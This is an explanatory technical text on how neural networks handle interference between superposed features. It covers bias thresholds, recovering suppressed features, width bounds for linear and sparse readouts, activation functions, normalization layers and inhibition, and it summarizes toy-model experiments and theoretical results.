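The result is still zero up to 0.309, but it equals r from 0.4 upwards, so a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.5 instead of 0.191. Much of the shrinkage therefore comes from having only one ReLU per feature, and a wider layer can reduce it.

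Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons with positive biases. The main experiment had 65 of them, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together they acted almost like a linear readout and tilted each output slightly upwards, which corrects for the chance that a weak reading reflects an active feature rather than interference.

These experiments show that negative biases are a good way to filter interference, but perhaps not the only one. The mostly polysemantic networks reached the same loss, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how.

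### Recovering a feature that its bias has silenced

The activation vector h can contain information about a feature even when the feature's output is zero. The network applies the threshold after computing h, so a pentagon feature with value 0.2 still changes h even though its output is zero.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tested whether a network could recover a feature after training had suppressed its output. The experiments used autoencoders with 16 features and four dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.1 and, when active, had a value between 0.2 and 1. The main experiment used 100 trained models in which two features, A and B, had exactly opposite directions.

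After the models learned to reconstruct their inputs, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on B's output. They froze the encoder, which compresses the input, and trained only the output weights and biases. B's output became almost zero on nearly every input. They then restored B's bias to a value saved before suppression and changed nothing else.

The measure of recovery was the AUROC, the probability that B's output is higher on a random input containing B than on a random input without it. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

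| Test | AUROC after restoring the bias |
|---|---|
| B alone against A alone | 0.946 |
| B with background features against background features without A or B | 0.840 |
| Ordinary mixed inputs | 0.815 |

Before the bias was restored, the AUROC on mixed inputs was 0.505. Restoring it helped, but with a detection threshold set for about 1% false positives, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

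Changing the bias moves the threshold without changing the order of the readouts, so it can recover a signal that the ReLU had cut off but can't separate B from interference with an equally high readout. This explains why the result was better for isolated features than against a background.

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes B's output larger without using the saved bias. The AUROC fell to 0.159, well below chance. A pushes B's readout further below zero than B does, so after taking the absolute value, B's output is larger for A than for B. An increase in B's output therefore doesn't by itself show that the network can detect B again.

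In a separate set of 30 models, the AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after restoring the bias. Restoring the output weights without the bias gave only 0.557, so most of the suppression in these models came from the bias. Models in which A and B started at right angles recovered about as well, so the effect didn't depend on A and B having opposite directions. Recovery was weaker in models that had learned their own feature directions, with an AUROC of 0.658.

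Restoring the bias failed when Samanta and colleagues let the encoder change during suppression. When the encoder learned as fast as the output layer, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to about 0.002. This left almost no signal in h for the threshold to block, so the AUROC after restoring the bias was 0.501, about chance.

A further experiment traced this loss to interference. It started from the suppressed models and trained the encoder and the other 15 outputs, leaving B's output out of the training objective. The length of B's direction still shrank to about 0.0025, but it stayed at exactly 0.2 when the training was repeated with B always set to zero in the inputs. With B's output excluded, storing B had no benefit but still disturbed the other readouts, so training removed most of it.

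Even then, a more flexible nonlinear classifier could detect B from h with an AUROC of 0.718, although adding a little noise reduced this to about 0.51. Samanta and colleagues caution that their models are small, that the method requires a saved copy of the earlier bias, and that keeping the encoder fixed guarantees that the representation survives. They did not test whether features suppressed in large language models behave the same way.

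## What happens when many features are active at once?

When many features are active at once, their interference adds up in every readout. A negative bias can remove this interference as long as the total stays small compared with an active feature's signal, but the number of false outputs grows quickly as more features become active.

### How interference adds up

Suppose k features are active, each with value 1, and the feature directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions. The readout of an absent feature i is then the sum of its overlaps with the k active features.

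Each overlap W_i·W_j is the coordinate of W_j along W_i. It averages zero, and its variance is 1/m, because the m squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add, and the interference has a standard deviation of

√(k/m).

Interference grows only with the square root of k, the number of active features, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Random directions also keep the root-mean-square overlap close to the minimum possible in a wide layer. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, their overlap is 0.032, and no arrangement of unit vectors can get below 0.03.

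Suppose m = 1,000 and a bias blocks every readout up to 0.5. With 20 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above zero. If the interference is normally distributed, about 2 of 10,000 absent features exceed the threshold. With 80 active features, the threshold is only 1.8 standard deviations above zero, and about 385 of the absent features fire.

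| Active features | Standard deviation | Absent features that fire | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 62 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.28 | 385 | 3 |
| 160 | 0.40 | 1,056 | 17 |

When k features are active, each receives interference from the other k − 1, so its readout is almost as noisy as an absent feature's. False outputs are still far more common than misses because far more features are absent than active. At k = 80, about five in six nonzero outputs are false.

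The number of active features also varies between inputs. If each of 10,000 features is active independently with probability 0.002, an average of 20 are active, but about 2% of inputs have 30 or more. With 30 active features, about 19 features that are absent from the input also fire, nearly ten times as many as with 20.

These figures depend on the normal approximation. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, tested a similar approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features. The approximation was used to predict the chance that at least one readout would be off by more than a set tolerance, and it became more accurate as such failures became rarer. Vompa also proved a bound that doesn't need the approximation. For random directions, the chance that an absent feature's readout exceeds t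 is at most exp(−mt²/(2k)). At k = 20, this bound allows an average of up to 19 false outputs, compared with the estimate of 2.

### Three effects of sparsity

Sparsity reduces the cost of interference in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A rare feature seldom interferes with other features, because it disturbs their readouts only when it is active. This is the only one of the three effects that helps a purely linear readout. It can't make superposition worthwhile by itself, because rarity reduces the interference and the benefit of storing the feature by the same factor.

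Two rare features are even less likely to be active together. If each is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². When a ReLU removes the errors that a single active feature causes, as it does for an antipodal pair, errors remain only when both features are active.

Sparsity also keeps the total interference small enough for a threshold to remove. An input has pn active features on average, so the standard deviation of the interference is about √(pn/m). In the example with 20 active features, almost every readout receives some interference on every input, but it is usually too weak to pass the threshold.

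Halving p halves how often a particular feature interferes and quarters the probability that two particular features are active together. It can reduce the number of false outputs by much more. In the table, going from 40 active features to 20 reduces false outputs from 62 to 2.

### Orthogonal blocks

Trained toy models often limit this accumulation by dividing their features into blocks that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces. Features in different blocks have zero overlap, so each feature can interfere only with the others in its own block. An antipodal pair is a block of two features in one dimension, and a pentagon is a block of five features in two dimensions.

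Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 on/off features, each active with probability 0.01. The layer could store the features as 1,000 antipodal pairs, or spread their directions evenly so that each feature overlaps slightly with many others. In both cases, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1.

With antipodal pairs, errors occur only when both members of a pair are active, and the total squared error averages 0.2 per input. With evenly spread directions, the interference in each readout has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the 20 or so active features also contribute a total of 0.2. But if the biases are zero, positive interference also causes errors in the readouts of absent features, which adds about 10. Negative biases and longer feature vectors can reduce the total to about 0.4, which is still twice the error with antipodal pairs.

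Elhage and colleagues tentatively suggest that the blocks form for a similar reason, because many features interfering at once could greatly increase the toy model's loss. Scherlis and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the lengths of the feature directions. They proved that if the capacities of all features add up to m, the maximum, the features must form mutually orthogonal blocks. But a single block containing every feature also satisfies this condition, so the theorem doesn't explain why the blocks are small.

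Within a block, each feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity. When all the features are in one large block, their capacities therefore determine their relative lengths. Separate blocks can each have their own scale, which seems to help the ReLU autoencoder but brings no benefit in the quadratic model, which forms a single large block.

Small blocks work less well when a layer has to store many features per dimension. Storing ten features per dimension in two-dimensional blocks, for example, would require 20 directions in each plane, spaced 18° apart, so neighbours would overlap by 0.95. A larger block can divide the same total squared overlap into many small overlaps, which a bias can filter more easily.

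### Guarantees for every input

The estimate √(k/m) describes a typical set of active features. A stricter requirement is that the readout be accurate for every set of up to k active features.

The simplest guarantee uses the largest overlap between feature directions. If no overlap exceeds μ in size and none of the k active features has a value above 1, the interference in any readout is at most kμ. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest of the roughly 50 million overlaps is about 0.18. This guarantees interference below 0.5 only for up to two active features, even though a typical input with 20 active features causes just two false outputs.

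Choosing the directions more carefully helps only up to a point, because the Welch bound keeps the largest overlap at 0.03 or more. The guarantee could therefore cover at most 16 active features. Shi and colleagues point out that this method can't guarantee accuracy for more than about √m active features when there are at least twice as many features as dimensions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that this is close to a limit on linear readouts, not just a weakness of the method. They required a single linear readout to estimate each of n features to within a fixed tolerance ε on every input with at most k active features. They proved that, up to constant factors that depend on ε, a width of k² log n is enough and a width of (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with k but only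 logarithmically with n.

The lower bound covers separate readout vectors as well as tied ones. This matters because feature directions can be nearly parallel to one another and still be easy to read. For instance, adding the same long vector to every feature direction causes little interference if all the readout vectors are nearly orthogonal to it. The proof therefore works with the n-by-n matrix of inner products between readout vectors and feature directions:

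1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each feature must be read correctly when it is active alone. The rank of the matrix is at most m.
2. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix like this with too low a rank must have a large off-diagonal entry. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair with interference greater than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are many such pairs. At least one readout must receive this much interference from 2k different features.
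4. At least k of those 2k features interfere with the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features produces an error greater than ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this limit if the features are on/off and each output must be positive exactly when its feature is active. The output is positive only when the linear readout exceeds −b_i, so the ReLU can detect a feature reliably only if a threshold on the linear readout could too. Garg and colleagues proved that the lower bound applies to this decoder. Shi and colleagues write that the bound does not apply to decoders with additional nonlinear computation, which is true of some more elaborate decoders but not of this one.

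### Reading the features jointly

Sparse optimization needs much less width because it estimates all the features together. One version, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed activation vector h. If an absent feature has a readout of 0.6 only because it overlaps with several active features, those features already account for the 0.6, and basis pursuit can correctly return zero for the absent one.

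Classical results in compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover every input with at most k active features exactly, given suitable directions, such as random ones. (The three directions of a triangle are not suitable, because they can cancel.)

The table compares the readouts, leaving out constant factors.

| Readout | What it must achieve | Width |
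|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Error below ε on every input with at most k active features | k² log n is enough, (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU, on/off features | Correct detection on every such input | Same as above |
| One linear map, random directions | Error below ε with high probability for a given set of k active features | k log n is enough |
| Sparse optimization, suitable directions | Exact recovery of every such input | k log(n/k) is enough |

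Vompa tested whether joint estimation also helps on activations from trained networks. It used sparse autoencoders, which learn to express activations as combinations of a few directions, and compared the usual single-step readout with two iterative methods. The first repeatedly corrected all its estimates using the part of the activation vector they had not yet explained. The second, matching pursuit, added one feature at a time and subtracted its contribution.

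On activations from the image model CLIP, matching pursuit and joint correction both raised the explained variance from 70% to about 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three methods explained 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the original activations with the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100 for the single-step readout, 0.041 for matching pursuit and 0.132 for 16 rounds of joint correction. Iteration therefore doesn't always help. The true features of these models are unknown, so these results don't measure how much interference each method removed.

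### What a single ReLU layer achieves on average

Neither the quadratic bound nor the sparse optimization result determines how well a single ReLU layer performs on average. The quadratic bound requires success on every set of k features. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, and failures on a few of these sets hardly affect the average loss if those sets almost never occur. The sparse optimization result assumes a joint calculation that a single ReLU layer can't perform, because each output depends on only one linear readout.

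Vompa's theorem, in the third row of the table, is closer to the average case because it applies to a set of k active features chosen independently of the random directions. Without other noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) keeps every linear readout within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 active features out of 10,000, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 2,300 dimensions. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every set, would need about 59,000, more than one per feature. A width nearly linear in k is therefore enough for a linear readout that is allowed to fail on rare sets.

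Trained networks may do better or worse than this because their directions are not random and their features are often correlated. Training can reduce the interference between features that often occur together, but correlations can also make strongly interfering features active together more often.

Guo and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders that stored all 10,000 features in 350 dimensions, with 50 active on average. Vompa's formula would require about 5,800 dimensions to keep every readout within 0.5 for 50 active features. But a low average loss doesn't require every readout to be accurate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

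## Do other activation functions and normalization layers suppress interference too?

Other activation functions can suppress interference if they shrink weak readouts more than strong ones, or negative readouts more than positive ones. The usual normalization layers do neither, because they rescale signal and interference together. This can keep the number of false detections steady, but it makes weak signals easier to miss.

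### What an activation function can do with one readout

Most activation functions compute each output from one readout, r. The output that minimizes squared error is the feature's average value over all inputs that give the readout r, so the ideal function depends on how feature values are distributed.

Suppose the interference is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the ideal output is

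1/(1 + exp(−(r − t)/σ²)), with t = 1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/p).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and its midpoint t is the detection threshold derived earlier for on/off features. If the feature values were normally distributed around zero, the ideal output would be a fixed fraction of r, so no nonlinear activation would help. For sparse features with a range of positive values, the ideal curve is nearly flat around zero and close to r for strong readouts.

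The table compares several functions on three properties that follow from this. The last two columns apply each function to the pentagon's readouts when the directions have length 1 and one feature has value 1. That feature's readout is 1, its two neighbours have readouts of 0.309, and the two distant features have readouts of −0.809. Biases are zero unless stated.

| Activation | Weak readouts become zero | Treats signs differently | Strong readouts pass unshrunk | Outputs for 1, 0.309, −0.809 | Total squared error |
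|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | No | No | Yes | 1, 0.31, −0.81 | 1.50 |
| ReLU | Only negative ones | Yes | Yes | 1, 0.31, 0 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, bias −0.309 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.69, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.309 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| GELU | No | Yes | Nearly, if large | 0.84, 0.19, −0.17 | 0.16 |
| SiLU | No | Yes | Nearly, if large | 0.73, 0.18, −0.25 | 0.26 |
| tanh | No | No | No | 0.76, 0.30, −0.67 | 1.13 |
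| Cube | Nearly | No | No, it distorts them | 1, 0.03, −0.53 | 0.56 |
| Square | Nearly | No | No, it distorts them | 1, 0.10, 0.65 | 0.88 |

Like changing the bias, switching to another increasing activation function can't reverse the order of a feature's readouts, so it improves the reported values more than detection. Shi and colleagues give no general width guarantee for these readouts because the result depends on both the activation function and the inputs.

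### Hard thresholds

JumpReLU outputs r if r is above a threshold t and zero otherwise. A ReLU with a bias of −t blocks the same readouts but also subtracts t from those that pass. In the pentagon, when a single feature is active, a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.309 reproduces every value above the threshold exactly. If the feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 0.010, compared with 0.016 for the best ReLU pentagon.

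The disadvantage of JumpReLU is that false outputs also pass at full size. With normally distributed interference of standard deviation 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2, the average squared error for an absent feature is about 0.0013 with JumpReLU and 0.00006 with a biased ReLU. JumpReLU needs a threshold of about 0.33 to match the ReLU on absent features. JumpReLU is also harder to train, because a small change in the threshold usually leaves the output unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust it.

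Researchers use hard thresholds mainly in sparse autoencoders, where shrinkage makes the estimated feature values too low. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) cites suggestive evidence that ProLU, which also uses its bias only to decide which readouts pass, works better than ReLU in sparse autoencoders. When *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, JumpReLU performed almost identically to BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of inputs. Having a threshold may therefore matter more than how it is set.

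Matching pursuit autoencoders read features one at a time. On the same benchmark, with more superposition, they explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. Better reconstruction can therefore come from fitting the interference, which is a reason to be cautious about matching pursuit.

### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input r by the probability that a standard normal variable is below r, and SiLU multiplies r by the sigmoid of r. Most networks use ReLU, GELU or a close variant in their hidden layers, according to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025).

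How much interference these functions suppress depends on the scale of the readouts. For a readout r near zero, both output about r/2 whether r is positive or negative, so they remove little interference. For large inputs, they behave almost like ReLU. If a network multiplies the pentagon's readouts by 10 before a GELU and divides by 10 afterwards, the three outputs are 1, 0.309 and almost exactly 0. A network can do this if it has separate weights before and after the activation. The tied autoencoder has no weights after its activation, so results from it probably understate how well GELU works in larger networks.

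### Functions that treat both signs alike

Tanh is an odd function, meaning that changing the sign of its input only changes the sign of its output. As a result, an antipodal pair does no better than giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other. Suppose one member of the pair has value x and output u. The other member is absent but has output −u, so the total squared error is (x − u)² + u², which is at least x²/2. Dropping one feature also gives an average error of x²/2. A bias would break the symmetry, but it would also make the output nonzero on blank inputs, which are the most common kind when features are very rare. Tanh also shrinks strong readouts more than weak ones, whereas suppressing interference would require shrinking weak ones more.

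A leaky ReLU multiplies negative readouts by a slope a instead of removing them, so it lies between a ReLU and a linear function. *Controlling Superposition* uses this slope to adjust how nonlinear the toy model is. For two rare on/off features, each active with probability p, an antipodal pair of the best length has an average error of about 2pa²/(1 + a²), while dropping one feature gives an error of about p. The pair's error is 2% of p at a slope of 0.1, 40% at 0.5, and 100% at 1, where the model is linear. If the features are rare enough, even a slope slightly below 1 therefore makes sharing a dimension better than dropping a feature.

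A symmetric function can still suppress interference if it shrinks weak readouts more than strong ones. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) studies odd powers, such as the cube, for features distributed symmetrically around zero. A cube turns 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves 1 and −1 unchanged. Suppose 20 of 10,000 features are active, each equal to 1 or −1, with random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The linear readouts have a total squared error of about 200, compared with 20 for outputting zero for every feature. Cubing the readouts reduces the error to about 5. The cube works poorly for intermediate values because it turns 0.5 into 0.125.

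The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues avoids interference in a different way. Its output is the sum of the squared activations, which expands to

Σ_i ‖W_i‖² x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j) x_i x_j.

The interference terms contain the product x_i x_j, so they are zero unless both features are active. The network computes one combined number instead of reading each feature separately, so the square doesn't have to remove interference. An autoencoder with a squared readout would still produce false outputs when only one feature is active, as the table shows.

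### Toy experiments that swap the activation

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (Lad and Kostolansky, 2023) compares tied autoencoders trained with six activation functions. The main experiment used 10 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. With tanh, the model kept the most important features and dropped the rest at every sparsity level, much as a linear model does. With GELU and SiLU, it formed many antipodal pairs but generally put no more than two features on a neuron. With a sigmoid, features overlapped throughout the model once they were even slightly sparse.

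In a smaller version with two features and one dimension, the GELU and SiLU models often used the dimension for only one feature even at high sparsity, where the ReLU model nearly always used it for both. This is consistent with their weak suppression of interference near zero, although training may also have missed better solutions.

Lad and Kostolansky also compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions. They found that only the ReLU models tended to settle at exactly 1 or 1/2 dimension per feature. They also report nearly 20 features per dimension for the sigmoid, which can't be a simple count, since 200 features in 20 dimensions allow at most 10. If they used the measure of Elhage and colleagues, which is based on the total squared length of the feature vectors, long vectors would inflate the result. A sigmoid needs vectors with a squared length of about 9.2 to output 0.01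 for an absent feature and 0.99 for a feature with value 1.

The blog post *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* extends the experiment to 26 activation functions besides ReLU. Non-negative, asymmetric and smooth functions produced the most superposition, and tanh produced very little. Losses were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001, and more superposition reduced them by at most a factor of ten. These small differences are hard to interpret because, when features are active 0.1% of the time, a model that always outputs zero has an average squared error of about 0.0003 per feature.

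### How the loss changes what needs suppressing

The loss can matter as much as the activation function, because it determines how heavily training penalizes false outputs. If 10,000 features have random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and one feature is active with value 1, interference in a linear readout adds about 10 to the squared error. Storing 1,000 features in dedicated dimensions and dropping the others gives an average squared error of only 0.9.

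If the loss uses the fourth power of each error instead, the interference adds about 0.03 to the loss, while dropping features still adds 0.9. A linear network now benefits from superposition, because many small errors add almost nothing to the loss.

A more extreme loss counts only the error on one chosen active feature. Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, and one of them is active. A linear readout returns the active feature's value exactly, and this is the largest of the 100 outputs. The loss is zero, even though the model has only two dimensions and no activation function. On this view, superposition requires only a loss that penalises errors on active features more than false outputs, not a nonlinear activation.

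The objection is that ignoring absent features in the loss removes the hard part of the task. In this example, if the active feature has value 1, its two neighbours each have an output of 0.998, and the total squared interference is 49. A later layer would have to work out which output belongs to the active feature. The loss counts only that output, so it acts as a hidden nonlinearity. Real networks may have some way to select the right output themselves, but the toy result doesn't show how.

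Large false outputs increase a language model's cross-entropy loss, even though that loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or word fragment). The probability comes from a softmax over all the possible tokens, so large false outputs reduce it.

### Softmax and SoLU

A softmax replaces each number with its exponential and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so each output depends on every readout. If the pentagon's readouts are first multiplied by 10, the softmax gives 0.998 for the active feature and about 0.001 for each neighbour. The softmax is good for identifying one active feature but not for reporting values, because a blank input gives 0.2 for all five features and two equally strong features get at most 0.5 each.

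SoLU, the softmax linear unit, keeps more information about size by multiplying each number by its softmax output:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) designed SoLU in *Softmax Linear Units* to make the neurons of transformers, the networks behind most language models, easier to interpret. They used it in the MLP layers, which apply an activation function to a wide layer of neurons. SoLU acts on those neurons, not on separate feature readouts as in the toy autoencoder.

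SoLU shrinks a vector more when its values are spread over many neurons than when they are concentrated in one. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of its length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps 25%. Features in superposition usually have to be spread over several neurons, so SoLU favours giving a feature its own neuron.

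Models with SoLU alone performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed this gap. The resulting models, with up to about 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron responded strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. With SoLU, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

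Elhage and colleagues concluded that the LayerNorm may let superposition back in. LayerNorm divides by the size of its input, so it enlarges a vector that SoLU has made small. It also cancels the softmax denominator:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The remaining function still favours large activations but acts on each neuron separately. An input of 4 produces about 80 times the output of an input of 1, so features with their own neurons dominate when active. When none of them is active, the LayerNorm can enlarge the weak, spread-out activations enough for later layers to use them.

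One of the researchers checked this by hand-sorting about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before. The check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to others when weakly active.

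They regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that the models need superposition. But they originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of activations and improve training, which could explain part of the recovery.

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 blocks, but by only about 1% in one built from ConvNeXt blocks. Hollard and colleagues take this to mean that the MobileNet designs depend on interference.

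The evidence for that is indirect, because the classifiers' true features are unknown and a new module can reduce accuracy for other reasons. Hollard and colleagues measured how closely the networks' feature maps aligned, and found that the alignment increased when they trained MobileNetV3 with SoLU. If alignment measures interference, as they assume, SoLU didn't reduce interference in that network.

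### Dividing by the length of the activation vector

RMSNorm divides an activation vector h by the root mean square of its coordinates. Apart from a constant factor and learned scales, it replaces h with h/‖h‖. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the coordinates, and then adds a learned shift. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

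With RMSNorm, the readout of feature i becomes W_i·h/‖h‖. This divides the signal and the interference by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Normalization makes a difference only when something with a fixed scale follows it, such as a bias.

If k features are active, each with value 1 and a random unit direction, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/m), as before, and h has a length of about √k. Dividing h by √k makes the signal 1/√k and gives the interference a standard deviation of 1/√m, which doesn't depend on k.

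The next table uses the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The threshold is 0.5 without normalization and 0.112 with it, so that both versions give the same results at k = 20.

| Active features | False outputs, no normalization | Missed, no normalization | False outputs, normalized | Missed, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.003 |
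| 40 | 62 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 80 | 385 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 160 | 1,056 | 17 | 2 | 136 |

Normalization works like a threshold that rises in proportion to the interference. As k grows, it keeps the number of false outputs constant, but active features fall below the threshold. One very strong feature can also push weaker ones below the threshold. If it has value 10, the length of h is about 10, so a feature with value 1 has a normalized signal of only about 0.1.

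When only one feature is active, normalization can instead make a weak feature detectable. In the pentagon, a feature with value 0.1 is below the cutoff of 0.309. Dividing by the length of h raises its readout to 1 and those of its neighbours to 0.309, so a bias of −0.309 can now remove the neighbours' readouts and keep the feature's. But the output is the same for every positive value, so information about the feature's strength is lost. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes the attention and MLP layers that follow RMSNorm in most open models as insensitive to the length of their input.

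Subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, can remove one kind of interference. If every feature direction has a component of 0.3 along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, this adds 0.09 to the overlap between each pair of features. With 20 active features, an absent feature's readout rises by 1.8, and subtracting the mean removes this shift. Mean subtraction probably matters little in trained language models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that their hidden vectors are on average already orthogonal to that direction, even in models that use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

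Normalization can suppress interference if a suitable nonlinearity comes first. A comment on the post *Re-examining LayerNorm* describes divisive normalization, a model from neuroscience that typically squares each activation before dividing by a sum of squares. After a ReLU, the pentagon's nonzero readouts are 1, 0.309 and 0.309. Squaring them and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08, so each neighbour falls from 31% of the signal to about 10%. All of this reduction comes from the squaring, because the division doesn't change the ratios.

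No experiment seems to have measured how LayerNorm or RMSNorm alone affects interference between known features. In the SoLU study, a 16-layer transformer with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU had a share of interpretable neurons about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. Hollard and colleagues compared LayerNorm with batch normalization, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of images. When they added SoLU, the MobileNet-style blocks lost 17% of their accuracy with LayerNorm and nearly 50% in their usual form, with batch normalization. ConvNeXt lost only 6% on average even with batch normalization, so they attribute its tolerance of SoLU mainly to parts of its design other than normalization.

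## How is interference kept down when a network computes with superposed features?

A network can compute with superposed features if it cancels false activations with negative weights, or spreads each result over many neurons so that errors average out. A deep network must also remove the remaining errors between layers, because each layer receives inputs that already contain interference and adds more.

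### How errors build up

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features. ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. If only feature 1 is on, but interference raises both x_1 and x_2 by 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.2 instead of 0. If the next layer combines two values that are each 0.2 too high, its result can be 0.4 too high, and one layer later the error can reach 0.8, almost as much as a true 1. Some errors cancel in practice, but overlaps between features in each layer add new ones.

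If features are either on or off, a threshold can stop the error from interference growing from layer to layer. As long as the error is always below 1/2, rounding restores the exact value, so no error passes to the next layer. If a feature can take any value, a readout of 0.9 may be correct, so the network can't simply round it to 1.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues require every readout to be within a fixed tolerance ε of the correct value on every input. A threshold that separates "on" from "off" isn't enough, because the gap between the two may be tiny. They prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold even though no further ReLU layer makes their AND separable.

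### Inhibition in the absolute-value model

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its input features, which are sparse and can be positive or negative. The network has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons and another ReLU at the output. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two hidden neurons per feature are enough to compute the absolute value exactly. With fewer, features have to share neurons.

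Suppose the positive parts of two features, a and b, share a neuron and all the weights are 1. Whenever a is 1, the output for b is also 1, and vice versa. Unequal weights make one of these errors smaller and the other larger. For example, the neuron could receive a with weight 2 and b with weight 1/2, and feed output a with weight 1/2 and output b with weight 2.

| Input | Neuron | Output a | Output b |
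|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

A second neuron that responds to a can remove the false 4 by inhibiting output b with a weight of −4 or lower. The inhibition doesn't have to cancel the 4 exactly, because the output ReLU turns any negative total into zero. Elhage and colleagues found this combination of unequal weights and inhibition in their trained models.

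As with other negative interference, the inhibition causes an error when both features are active. If the inhibitory weight is −5 and both features are 1, the shared neuron contributes 5 to output b and the inhibition cancels it, leaving output b at 0.

### Is inhibition in vision models a sign of superposition?

Negative weights also have uses unrelated to superposition. A banana detector may need them to avoid responding to a duck's yellow bill. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such uses from the suppression of interference. A maximally tense image strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same feature at once. They measured both effects by multiplying each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation, then summing the positive and negative products separately.

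The absolute-value model was first retrained with six inputs and 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons. With 12 neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, inputs increasingly excited and inhibited unrelated outputs too. The models still worked because excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct output.

A second model computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Inhibition appeared even when the network had enough neurons to avoid superposition, because it computed XOR by subtracting AND from OR. Inhibition alone is therefore not a sign of superposition. Narrowing the hidden layer added the same unrelated excitation and inhibition as before.

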